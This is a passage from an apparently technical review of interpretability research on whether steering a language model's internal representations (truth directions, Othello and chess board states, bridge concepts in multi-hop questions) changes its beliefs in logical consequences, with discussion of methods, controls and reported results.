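*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov et al., 2025) has the closest published measure to the propagation ratio, although it changes beliefs with text in the prompt rather than by steering. For example, if a speaker says "I prefer reading social observers", the odds that their favourite author is Jane Austen rather than William Shakespeare should shift accordingly. For models of up to about 15 billion parameters, the slope of observed against expected shifts in log odds was between 0.30 and 0.48. The correlation was higher, at 0.48 to 0.74, but a model whose shifts were always a third of the expected size would have a perfect correlation. The low slopes may partly reflect the test sentences, which were much less probable than the authors' names. Even so, a low ratio in a steered model may reflect a general tendency to under-react rather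 than a fault in the steering. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applies the same comparison to beliefs that a linear probe reads from activations, so the method does not have to rely on a model's answers.

### Raising and lowering a premise

If Q entails H, then H must be at least as probable as Q. If steering raises the probability of "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" to 0.82, and the model is certain that Rome is in Italy, then the probability of "The Eiffel Tower is in Italy" must be at least 0.82. Checking this requirement, P'(H) ≥ P'(Q), doesn't involve estimating how likely H is without Q, and the requirement holds even if the steering vector has disturbed other beliefs.

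Lowering Q doesn't necessarily require lowering H, because H may have other support. Suppose steering lowers the probability of "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" from 0.98 to 0.10, and assume that if the tower isn't in Paris, the probability that it is elsewhere in Europe is 0.95. The probability of "The Eiffel Tower is in Europe" should then fall by only (1 − 0.95) × 0.88, or about 0.04, so a model that hardly changes its answer is right. If we assume a probability of 0.30 that the tower is elsewhere in France, the expected fall for "The Eiffel Tower is in France" is about 0.62. A test that lowers a premise should use consequences like this one, whose probability is expected to fall substantially.

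Schouten and colleagues build the asymmetry into their scoring. When a prompt denies a supporting premise, they count an error if the hypothesis becomes more probable, but not if its probability stays the same, because the denial may have removed only one reason to believe the hypothesis.

Steering the consequence instead of the premise reverses the pattern. If a vector lowers the probability of "The Eiffel Tower is in France" to 0.10, then the probability of "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" has to be 0.10 or lower for the two to be consistent.

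### The negation check

A proposition and its negation should have probabilities that add up to 1:

P(Q) + P(not-Q) = 1

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) includes this kind of coherence among its conditions for calling a representation belief-like, along with giving the same answer when a sentence is reworded. The sum may be wrong before any steering, so the researcher should check it both before and after. In the invented world of *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, the average negation error was 0.22 before the edits and 0.23 after, so the edits caused little of the error.

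The check is good at catching a vector that only makes the model say "true" more often. Say a model gives a statement 0.40 and its negation 0.60, and steering changes these to 0.60 and 0.80. The statement seems to have gained 0.20, but the sum has risen from 1 to 1.40. Schouten and colleagues cancel this bias by combining the two values:

combined P(Q) = ½[1 − P(not-Q) + P(Q)]

In the example, the combined value is 0.40 before and after steering, so belief in the statement has not changed. But the combined values for the statement and its negation always add up to 1, so the check has to use the raw numbers.

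A steering vector can pass a propagation test even if it changed something other than belief. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that properties such as "most Westerners believe this" are coherent, just as belief is.

### Controls for propagation

The most familiar control is to test facts that should stay fixed. Some of these should be close to the target, because in Shi's experiments plain fine-tuning of Qwen2.5 7B preserved 83 per cent of the unrelated facts that the model had known, but only 42 per cent of facts with the same relation and a different subject.

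Another control uses statements that are associated with Q but not implied by it. For example, marble is associated with Rome, but moving an iron tower there gives little reason to believe "The Eiffel Tower is made of marble", so the expected shift for this statement is close to zero. If it rises along with "The Eiffel Tower is in Italy", the vector is probably spreading associations.

The researcher also needs questions whose answer is never the steered word. On a standard set of 300 two-hop cases, plain fine-tuning brought Qwen2.5 7B to 71 per cent, but in 241 of those cases the answer was the object that Shi had trained the model to say. The same model scored 30 per cent when the new object was only the bridge. Even that score was inflated, because the answers to 31 of the 213 questions appeared in the training text. Without those questions, it fell to 21 per cent, while the untouched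 model's score barely changed. With steering, the researcher can look for such leaks in the text used to build the vector.

### Written reasoning and single-pass answers

A model that writes out its reasoning can state the bridge entity in the text. Once it has written "The tower is in Rome", it can find the river through Rome as easily as if the question had named the city. A correct answer then shows that steering changed the first step, which the direct question had already established, and that the model can use what it has written. A model that has to answer immediately must instead combine the new location with its knowledge of Rome within its activations. Written reasoning can also lower the score, because it gives the model more chances to recall that the tower is in Paris and correct itself. Scores for the two kinds of answer therefore measure different things, and each needs its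 own unsteered baseline.

Getting a model to answer without reasoning first takes some care. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) puts a prompt before each question to encourage a direct answer, and reports accuracy separately for the edited fact, the unedited fact and the two-hop question. Greenblatt marked Gemini's answers wrong if they included any reasoning. Extra computation can still improve an immediate answer. When the prompt included the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question, Gemini 3 Pro's two-hop score rose from 46 to 60 per cent, although the numbers contained no information about the problem. In a steering experiment, this filler would also add positions where the vector could act, so the steered and unsteered runs should contain the same amount of it.

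## Does changing one square on an internal game board change which moves follow?

If one disc on a game board changes colour, the rules determine exactly which moves become legal, which become illegal and which stay as they were. A researcher who steers a game-playing model can therefore mark every consequence right or wrong, whereas people can disagree about what else would change if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome. The target proposition is a statement such as "the disc on E6 is black", and the change propagates if the model's predicted moves match the legal moves on the altered board.

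Most of this research uses Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A legal move must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and one the player already has on the board. The trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on several squares.

### Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in Othello. Its only input was the list of squares played so far, without the rules or a picture of the board. The main version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. Memorization can't explain this, because a version trained on games with only three of the four possible opening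 moves did almost as well (0.02 per cent).

Li and colleagues trained a probe for each square to find out whether the model kept track of the board. Each probe read the residual stream at the latest move and classified its square as empty, black or white. Linear probes misclassified at least 20 per cent of squares. Probes with one hidden layer misclassified 1.7 per cent at the best layer, compared with about 26 per cent on an untrained model.

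They then used the probes to change the board. To turn a white disc black, they held the probe fixed and adjusted the activation until the probe read "black":

x' = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here x is the residual stream at the latest move, L measures how far the probe's reading is from the altered board, and α is the step size. They took several such steps at one layer, let the model compute the next layer, and repeated this up to the last layer. The list of moves in the input stayed the same.

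For an altered board with N legal moves, Li and colleagues took the model's N most probable moves and counted as errors both the illegal moves on that list and the legal moves missing from it. On 1,000 altered boards that could occur in a real game, the intervention reduced the average from 2.68 errors to 0.12. On 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. Because the model's list is as long as the list of legal moves, each illegal move on it means a legal one is missing, so errors come in pairs. The steered model's list must therefore have matched the legal moves exactly for at least 94 per cent of the reachable boards and 97 per cent of the unreachable ones.

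The result for unreachable boards is more informative, because no training game could have included examples of which moves follow from them. Also, the probes were trained only on what was on each square and not, like SAKE's map, on consequences, so the model's remaining layers had to compute the moves from the altered square.

### "Mine" and "yours"

The linear probes failed because they were trained to classify discs by colour. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on the same model to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Accuracy rose from 75 per cent to 99.6 per cent. Because the players alternate, a black disc is "mine" at one move and "yours" at the next, so no single direction can represent "black" throughout a game.

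The vector addition described earlier is enough for steering if the vector represents the right property. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" vector for a square at every layer, and average errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, about as low as with the gradient method. They also erased discs by adding the "empty" vector, which cut errors from 2.73 to 0.02. A truth direction could fail as the "black" probe did if the model organizes the information differently from the researcher.

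The model sometimes has another way to find legal moves besides using its internal board. From about the middle of a game, it often computed all the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the whole board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough near the end, when most squares are full and an empty one is more likely to be legal. Moves computed this way would not change when the internal board is edited, but steering still reduced errors from 1.99 to 0.11 in the second half of games.

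### Why later layers put the disc back

Li and colleagues illustrate their method with a game in which they flipped the disc on C4 at layer 5. When they probed the next layer, the disc had its old colour again. They flipped it there too, and after repeated interventions the later layers stopped restoring the old colour.

The restoration occurs because the intervention changes the residual stream only at the latest move. At the next layer, attention still reads from the unchanged earlier moves and brings back information about the original board. Nanda and colleagues also had to steer several layers to change the model's predictions. They suggest that information written by earlier layers may survive in the residual stream, or that the model may repair its own computation after a disturbance, as other researchers have observed in language models.

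Intervening only at the deepest layers fails for a different reason. Too few layers remain to compute new moves from the altered board. A probe would still detect the altered board, so the intervention would appear to have succeeded even though the model's predicted moves had barely changed.

More recent experiments show that editing a single layer can be enough if it is at the right depth. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) trained their own Othello model and altered its activations at one layer. Steering with a linear probe worked best after the fourth of eight layers and failed from the sixth onwards. They also blocked the model's attention to earlier moves. Blocking it in only the last two layers hardly affected the model's predictions, but blocking it from the fifth layer on made them clearly worse. The model therefore seems to assemble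 the board by about the fifth layer and compute moves from it afterwards. Layers that are still assembling the board can undo an earlier edit, and a later edit comes after the model has started using the old board. Brodjian and colleagues tried a wide range of steering strengths, which may be why a single-layer edit worked in their model when the one on C4 did not.

An edit that changes a model's next prediction may not affect later ones. In a second environment, a simulated world of two moving discs, Brodjian and colleagues changed one disc's position inside the model. The next predicted frame showed the disc in its new place, but one frame later it had largely returned to its old path. The change lasted only when they also rewrote the preceding frames to match. The Othello results above all concern only the next move, so they don't show whether an altered square would still affect predictions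 several moves later.

### Erasing a chess piece

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) studies chess, which has more kinds of piece and more complicated rules than Othello. Karvonen mainly wanted to know whether the Othello results depended on random games, since Nanda and colleagues' technique had worked poorly on a version of Othello-GPT trained on human games. Karvonen trained models with 8 and 16 layers on 16 million human chess games, written in standard notation and read one character at a time. Linear probes on the 16-layer model identified the contents of 99.6 per cent of squares.

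In each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen found a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted the vector for that piece on that square. The text of the game still implied that the piece was there. Karvonen then sampled five moves and checked them against the rules, once with the piece on the board and once without it.

| Model | Steered? | Legal with the piece on the board | Legal with the piece removed |
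|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | No | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 16 layers | Yes | 85.4% | 92.0% |
| 8 layers | No | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 8 layers | Yes | 81.8% | 90.4% |

The rise from about 41 to 92 per cent overstates how much propagated. Without steering, most of the illegal moves were attempts to move the missing piece, which Karvonen had chosen because the model was about to move it. A vector that only made the model less likely to move that piece would remove most of these errors. But the steered model also made moves that were legal only with the piece gone, such as moving its queen onto the vacated square. These moves are better evidence of propagation, because a model that only avoided moving the piece would not have made them. They made up at least 6.6 per cent of the 16-layer model's moves, the gap between 92.0 and 85.4.

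The remaining 8 per cent of moves were illegal even with the piece removed. Ordinary mistakes explain few of them, since the unsteered model almost never made an illegal move on the real board. The model may sometimes have moved the erased piece anyway, which would mean the erasure was incomplete. Steering may also have damaged the model's representation of the rest of the board. In one example, after Karvonen erased the pawn on C2, the probe's picture of the other pawns became less distinct.

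Some of the 8 per cent may instead be failures of propagation. Removing a piece can expose the player's own king to a check that does not exist on the real board, and the player's next move must answer it. A model could treat the square as empty and still miss the check. Sorting the illegal moves by type, as Cohen and colleagues did with wrong answers in RippleEdits, would distinguish these explanations. Unlike the Othello scoring, this test checks only the moves the model makes, so a steered model that wrongly ruled out some newly legal moves would not score lower.

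Later chess experiments suggest that the choice of vector and its strength matter a good deal. In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) compared edits made with linear probes and edits made with sparse autoencoder features. Judged by the probability of legal moves, the probe edits succeeded 88 per cent of the time and the autoencoder edits 41 per cent. Davis and Sukthankar (2025) had earlier found, in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)*, that the strength of an edit must fall exponentially as the game gets longer for the model's output to remain valid.

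### Boards that researchers can read but not change

As with truth probes, researchers cannot always steer what a board probe can read. Brodjian and colleagues trained the same kind of model on simpler versions of Othello to find out when a board that a probe can read can also be changed. One version lets players place a disc next to any of their own, another leaves trapped discs unflipped, and a third makes both changes. The researchers then flipped one disc in the model's internal board and scored its predictions from −1 (fits the original board) to +1 (fits the altered board).

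They steered with a linear probe and also tried what they call an inverse map, a small network that takes a description of the desired board and produces a whole activation to replace the model's own. In the table, a readability of 1 means the linear probe reads the board perfectly.

| Rules | Readability | Score with linear probe | Score with inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.81 |
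| Simpler placement, with flipping | 0.947 | +0.35 | +0.66 |
| Simpler placement, no flipping | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flipping | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.93 |

In the last row, the board is perfectly readable but steering has almost no effect. Under those rules, a disc's colour depends only on its square, and every game fills in the same checkerboard in a different order. A disc of the other colour never appears on a given square, so learning what would follow from one wouldn't improve the model's predictions. Brodjian and colleagues propose that a model comes to rely on a board-like state only when accurate prediction requires one. In standard Othello, working out the board from a list of moves is complicated and every prediction depends on it, so it is more efficient to work it out once and reuse the result.

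The third row is harder to explain this way, because legal moves in that game still depend on colour. Fitting the inverse map to a single point in the game, instead of all points together, raised its score to +0.86. The model could therefore use an altered board, but neither the linear probe nor the map fitted to all points had produced one. A failed steering vector is thus weak evidence that a model has no belief to change.

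*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) is a more direct challenge. Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 chess models and concluded that in most of them the board read by a probe has no causal role in choosing moves. They tried to make each model play illegal moves by steering the game towards positions where the probe read the board badly, but this was often less effective than playing at random. When it did work on models trained on large datasets, the model's illegal move was usually also illegal on the board the probe read. The directions that most affected the probe were also nearly perpendicular to those that most affected the next move.

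These results conflict less with the Othello findings than they seem to. Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer, where edits to the Othello board no longer work, and they did not alter any activations. Their models could have used a board in the middle layers and left a readable but unused copy in the last layer.

### From squares to facts about the world

Othello-GPT's world consists of only 64 squares with three possible states each, so researchers can train a probe for every square and list every consequence of a change. Nobody has a comparable list of the propositions a language model holds, or of the links between them.

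Othello also has one fixed set of rules, whereas a language model handles news, fiction, jokes and mistakes. This difference may matter less than it seems. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained single models on two versions of the game with different rules. A vector from a probe trained on one version changed the model's internal board in the other version nearly as well as a vector made for that version. The models had learned a board that was largely shared between the two versions, and they handled conflicts between the rules separately. However, two similar games vary far less than ordinary text.

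The most important difference between OthelloGPT and a language model is probably how often each has to compute consequences. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), OthelloGPT first updates its board and then uses it to predict legal moves. Training on 20 million games of up to 60 moves required that second step around a billion times. Ordinary text rarely requires a language model to work out which river flows past the Eiffel Tower from the city it stands in, so the model may store the two facts separately. Practically all of its training text also places the tower in Paris, which makes the tower's location rather like a disc that always has the same colour. But other landmarks are in other cities, so learning what follows from a landmark's location in general would still be of some use in predicting text.

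Even game-playing models do not always develop a shared state for the same board. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes earlier work in which the version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games may predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that leads to the same board. If the model does not treat the two boards as the same, there is no reason to expect a change to one to carry over to the other. Karvonen's chess models also learned from human games, but from over a hundred times as many, so the amount of data may matter more than who played.

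These tests cover only one-step consequences, since legal moves follow directly from the board with no bridge entity in between. Longer sequences are harder even without steering. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports results for seven language models trained on the full set of random games. All seven made errors on fewer than 0.1 per cent of single moves, but the error rate rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent when they had to produce two moves in a row.

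## Does moving a premise towards "false" lower belief in what it entails?

In a study first posted in 2024 and revised in 2025, Schouten and colleagues pushed premises towards "false" inside a model and tested whether this lowered its belief in conclusions that depended on them. In Llama 2 13B, apparent belief fell for conclusions that the premises entailed and rose for conclusions that they contradicted. The largest change was a fall of about ten percentage points.

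### The premise experiment

The sentences come from EntailmentBank, a dataset of grade-school science questions with the facts that support each right answer. One question asks whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June. Below the question and its two options, the prompt adds lines like these:

- The statement "New York is located in the northern hemisphere." is correct.
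- The statement "December is during the winter for New York." is correct.
- Answering the question with "(A) December" is correct.

The last line is the hypothesis, and the lines before it are its premises. Here the premises entail the hypothesis. If the hypothesis named June, the premises would contradict it. Changing "correct" to "incorrect" negates a line.

Schouten and colleagues took the residual stream h at the full stop that ends the hypothesis and turned it into a probability:

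p = σ(h·θ)

Here θ is a truth direction and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. They found θ in several ways, including logistic regression and the difference of means that Marks and Tegmark used. The regression learned weights that use the difference between the activations for the "correct" and "incorrect" versions of a line to predict which version is true.

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) works without being told which version is true. It looks for a direction that makes this quantity small:

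[1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻)]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The activations x⁺ and x⁻ belong to the "correct" and "incorrect" versions. The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when one of them is close to 0, which stops the search from giving both versions a probability of 0.5. CCS often failed to converge on a good direction with these data, so the steering experiment used a new variant, contrast-consistent reflection, which searches for a plane across which the two activations are mirror images.

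For steering, Schouten and colleagues fitted the directions to hypotheses that followed affirmed premises. They then pushed the premises backwards along θ in layers 8 to 14 of the model's 40, at the word "correct" and the full stop after it. Each push was as long as the distance between the average true line and the average false line, so with the difference-of-means direction, one push moves the average true line to where the average false line was. Finally, they read the hypothesis again along the same direction.

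Logistic regression produced the most accurate probe, at 98 per cent in its best layer compared with 92 or 93 per cent for the other two methods, but steering along its direction had the least effect on the hypotheses. The studies of truth probes described earlier also found that the most accurate probe did not give the best direction for steering.

### Is ten points a small fall?

Labelling the premises "incorrect" in the prompt gives a rough comparison for steering. At layer 17, where the difference-of-means probe was most accurate, this label lowered the probe's average for entailed hypotheses from 0.86 to 0.58 and raised its average for contradicted ones from 0.17 to 0.42. The largest effect of steering was a little over a third of the effect of changing the label.

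Changing the premise's label in the text still left entailed hypotheses at 0.58. That may be reasonable, because a model can know that New York's days are shortest in December whatever the prompt says about winter. The label lowered the hypotheses by 0.28, so we should expect steering to lower them by at most 0.28 times the change in the premise's own probability. If steering lowered that probability by about 0.36, the observed fall of 0.10 matches that expectation. If it moved the premise fully from true to false, about two thirds of the expected fall is missing. Schouten and colleagues report how far the hypotheses moved but not how far the premises did, so we can't tell which of these happened.

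Other evidence suggests that steering a statement can easily change whether the model labels that statement true. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) steers statements along difference-of-means directions and counts how often the model's label switches between "True" and "False". The label switched in almost all cases for every model except Qwen, and on one dataset it always switched for Qwen too. But these figures are for the layer and strength that switched the most labels. Schouten and colleagues took their settings from Marks and Tegmark, so their steering may have moved the premises less.

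The push also changed only two tokens in each premise, so the model could still read "December" and "winter" from unaltered positions. In Othello-GPT, unaltered earlier moves were enough to restore a flipped disc to its original state.

### Other explanations for the fall

The same direction is used both to steer and to read, so the probe might give a lower probability only because attention copied some of the added vector from the premise to the hypothesis. However, such copying would lower the "correct" and "incorrect" versions of a hypothesis alike, and the combined score described earlier cancels that shift. Copying also would not explain a rise in the probability of contradicted hypotheses.

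The combined score also protects against a bias towards one answer. *The Truth Was Never Gone* describes such a bias in a Gemma model. Pushing along a truth direction made truthful answers more common when the truth was one of two possible values and less common when it was the other. This happened at all nine steering strengths that had any effect. Scoring only one of these two kinds of trial would have made the bias look like a change in truthfulness.

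The possibility that steering just garbles the premises is harder to rule out. A garbled premise neither supports nor contradicts a hypothesis, so belief in entailed hypotheses could fall and belief in contradicted ones could rise. Pushes of the same length along the logistic regression direction had a weaker effect, which shows that the direction matters, but a random vector of that length would have been a stricter control.

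The most serious problem is that the entailed hypotheses in EntailmentBank are also the right answers to science questions, and the contradicted ones are wrong answers. If steering only made the model treat the whole prompt as unreliable, its belief in the right answers would fall and its belief in the wrong ones would rise, even if it never reasoned from the premises.

False statements in a prompt can make a language model less likely to complete unrelated sentences correctly. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 8B complete sentences about who speaks which language. The correct completion was 4.55 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones, although one person's language has no logical bearing on another's. They propose that models learn this because falsehoods cluster in ordinary text,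 so a model predicts text better if it raises the probability of further falsehoods after one appears. In a labelled collection of news articles, two events mentioned in the same article were both marked as definitely false about twice as often as they would be if falsehoods were independent.

Ravfogel and colleagues also steered the model by adding a truth vector at layer 11. The correct completion tended to become more probable, even after false sentences. But they added the vector at every token, including those of the sentence the model was completing, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of one statement on another.

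Steering a true but irrelevant premise would help separate inference from general distrust. If moving "Bark covers a tree" towards "false" lowered the December answer just as much, the original result would be weak evidence about entailment. Another test could use conclusions that the model cannot check against what it learned in training. The study's second dataset, SNLI, consists of descriptions of pictures. "Four children are playing in some water" supports "The children are wet", but a model without the picture has no other information about whether they are. Schouten and colleagues probed the model on SNLI but ran the steering experiment only on EntailmentBank.

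Valid arguments with implausible conclusions would also separate the two. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) uses such arguments to measure how much more accurately models recognise a valid argument when its conclusion is plausible. It builds separate steering vectors for validity and plausibility.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares two logic prompts that can differ only in the truth value assigned to one fact, chosen so that the model's answer flips. It then patches activations from one run into the other and measures how far the balance between "True" and "False" moves back, so it doesn't need a truth probe to read the conclusion. Stored knowledge is less of a problem because the prompt assigns the truth values, but a patch can carry over more than a truth value.

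### Irrelevant and scrambled premises

If a truth direction tracks belief, then a premise with no bearing on the hypothesis should not change the reading. Schouten and colleagues tested this by changing the prompt, without steering. They first defined the premise effect, which is the hypothesis's probability after an affirmed premise minus its probability with no premise:

PE = p(h; q⁺) − p(h)

They then expressed four kinds of error as multiples of this effect. The table gives the results for difference-of-means directions in Llama 2 13B, each at its most accurate layer.

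| Score | What it measures | Direction fitted without premises | Direction fitted with premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Change after a scrambled premise | 1.48 | 0.70 |
| E2 | Change after an irrelevant premise | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| E3 | How far a denied premise moves the hypothesis the same way as an affirmed one | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| E4 | Gap between affirming and denying the premise | 1.39 | 1.33 |

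E1 and E2 should be zero. Scrambling turned the premise "Fog is made of water droplets." into "Biy ax pxss mh cqbsx kmasluhk." With the direction fitted without premises, this kind of gibberish changed the reading about one and a half times as much as the real premise did. The steering experiment used directions fitted with premises. These did better, but gibberish still changed the reading 70 per cent as much as the real premise did.

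Part of the E2 error may be legitimate because some of the irrelevant premises are close to the topic. They were sentences that EntailmentBank's annotators had considered but not used. For a question about why fog reduces visibility, one mentions that clouds and dust block light. This explanation does not apply to random letters.

E3 and E4 describe two different ways of treating a premise, so a model need not score low on both. If a model accepts the prompt's labels, it should respond in opposite ways to "correct" and "incorrect", which gives a low E3 and a high E4. If it instead relies on its own assessment of each premise, the label should have no effect, and E4 is zero. The direction fitted with premises shows the first pattern, so it mostly reflects what the prompt asserts.

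The steering result is limited evidence about stored beliefs because the premises were in the prompt, and the steering acted on the words that declared them correct. In an equivalent test, the prompt would contain "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", and steering that sentence towards "false" would make "The Eiffel Tower is in Italy" less probable. The model would be giving less weight to a statement in its prompt, but its stored location for the tower might not have changed.

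The errors make any single reading unreliable, but they don't cancel the ten-point fall, which is an average over many questions and has the expected sign for both kinds of hypothesis. Schouten and colleagues conclude that truth directions play a causal part in inference, but that current probes are too incoherent to justify calling their readings the model's beliefs.

### Truth directions and the word "not"

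The study used the labels "correct" and "incorrect" instead of grammatical negation, partly because "Four children are not playing in some water" still suggests that there are four children. Each label also appears in both true and false lines, so the direction cannot simply track the label. Many truth directions come from plain affirmative sentences, and these directions have often performed poorly on sentences with "not".

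Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained small neural networks as probes on LLaMA 30B. The probes were 81–83 per cent accurate on scientific facts, a topic left out of their training. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41 per cent, worse than guessing. Training the probes on the affirmative versions of the same facts, plus 550 negated statements about companies, raised accuracy to only 53–60 per cent.

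CCS had an accuracy of only 50 to 57 per cent, where 50 is the lowest possible score, even though its training requires the probabilities of a sentence and its negation to add up to 1. In two of the three layers tested, the CCS probes had mostly learned to detect negation. They gave affirmative sentences an average probability of 0.97 or 0.99 and negated ones 0.04 or 0.01. Such a probe passes the negation check almost perfectly without distinguishing true sentences from false ones.

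Later work found that the results depend heavily on the model and the layer. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that the weakness lay more in the models than in the probes. It trains probes on affirmative statements and tests them on negated ones, using models from Llama 2 7B to Llama 3.1 70B. The probes still generally worked after simple logical changes to a statement, although the study counts any result better than chance as success.

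Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, examined the problem at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. A probe trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" classified sentences of that kind almost perfectly from layer 4 onward. But from layer 4 to layer 10, it rated almost all true negated sentences as false and almost all false ones as true. By the middle layers, it classified both kinds of sentence well.

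They explain this with two directions that Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed in 2024. One points from false to true for every sentence, and the other reverses when the sentence contains a negation. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth and the general one for about 10 per cent. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33 per cent, and after that the general direction accounted for more. Bürger and colleagues examined only layer 12, so the two-part structure they found may be a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed way of representing truth.

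This account doesn't fully explain the 2023 failures, because Levinstein and Herrmann probed only layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model, all well past the middle. Their older model, more varied statements and more complex probes could each have contributed.

The early layers are the main concern for steering. Schouten and colleagues intervened between 20 and 35 per cent of the way through their model, which overlaps with the layers where Poulis and colleagues found the reversal. There, a vector built only from affirmative sentences could push a negated premise towards "true" when the researcher meant to push it towards "false". The model's belief in the premise's consequences would then move the wrong way, even if its inference was sound.

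The truth direction also depends on the wording around a statement. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the direction became almost perpendicular to the one for the bare statements. A researcher should therefore fit the vector using the same prompt format as the propagation test.

Probes become less reliable at reading a consequence as the consequence takes more work to check. In the same study, a probe trained on claims about how many of two listed cities are in a given country scored 0.57 on lists of five cities, where 0.5 is chance. A probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82, so the activations did contain the information, but along a different direction. With sums of two or three operations, the activations for true and false statements largely overlapped. If a consequence takes several steps to work out and its probe reading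 doesn't change when the premise is steered, the probe may have failed even though the belief propagated.

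## Does swapping a hidden concept change the answer to a multi-hop question?

In the experiment by Schouten and colleagues, the prompt included the premises. A multi-hop question leaves out its bridge entity, so the model has to supply it. Researchers can therefore replace the model's internal representation of the bridge with that of another entity without changing the question. The answer should change to fit the replacement if the model uses the bridge to work it out, but stay the same if the model has memorized the whole chain and answers without using the bridge.

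In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) ran this test on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The answer is Austin, and the bridge is Texas. They found features, which are directions in activation space that each correspond to a recognizable concept. Features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

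This result is clear, but it comes from one question, and the researchers first had to find the right features for it. To learn how often such swaps work, they needed a quick way to find a direction for almost any concept.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, also from Anthropic, look for directions that dispose a model to say a particular word. They start with the residual stream at one layer and token position and calculate how a tiny change there would alter the residual stream after the last layer, at the same position and at every later one. The result is a table of derivatives called a Jacobian matrix. They average these matrices over token positions and over 1,000 passages of text:

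J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over all t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the final vector at position t′. To predict a token, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix W_U to score every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying W_U by J_ℓ therefore gives one direction per token at layer ℓ, and moving the residual stream along a token's direction tends to raise that token's score.

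In a single prompt, a push might make "ant" more likely for a reason specific to that prompt. Averaging over many texts leaves the directions that generally make the word more likely, either immediately or later. The tool is called a lens because it can also read an activation. Gurnee and colleagues score the activation against every direction and list the words that match best. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads a question about the legs of an animal that spins webs, "spider" appears on the list at middle layers, although neither the question nor the answer contains it. The lists are mostly noise in the first third of the model, become meaningful about 38 per cent of the way through, and mainly show the next word after about 92 per cent.

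To swap two concepts, they use

h' = h + V(c* − c), where c = V⁺h

The columns of V are the two directions, c holds the amount of each direction in the activation, and c* is c with its two numbers swapped. V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, needed because the two directions may overlap. If an activation contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", it contains 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant" after the swap. The rest of the activation stays the same.

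### From spider to ant

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the hidden concept "spider" for "ant" at every token position, the top answer became "6". A vector that only made the model more likely to say "ant" would have produced "ant" instead. A swap also worked across languages. When asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the model normally gives the Chinese word for "big". After they swapped the English words "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer", it gave the Chinese word for "long".

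They repeated the test on 50 two-hop questions, replacing the true bridge concept with a random one from the same category. The answer implied by the replacement became the model's most probable answer in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

These rates come from favorable cases, because every bridge in the set is a single token and the unaltered Sonnet 4.5 answers almost all the questions correctly. Leaving out questions that a model cannot answer is reasonable, and RippleEdits does the same, but the resulting rates don't represent multi-hop questions in general. If a model could answer 60 per cent of a broader set without written reasoning, and swaps worked on 70 per cent of those questions, swaps would work on only 42 per cent of the whole set.

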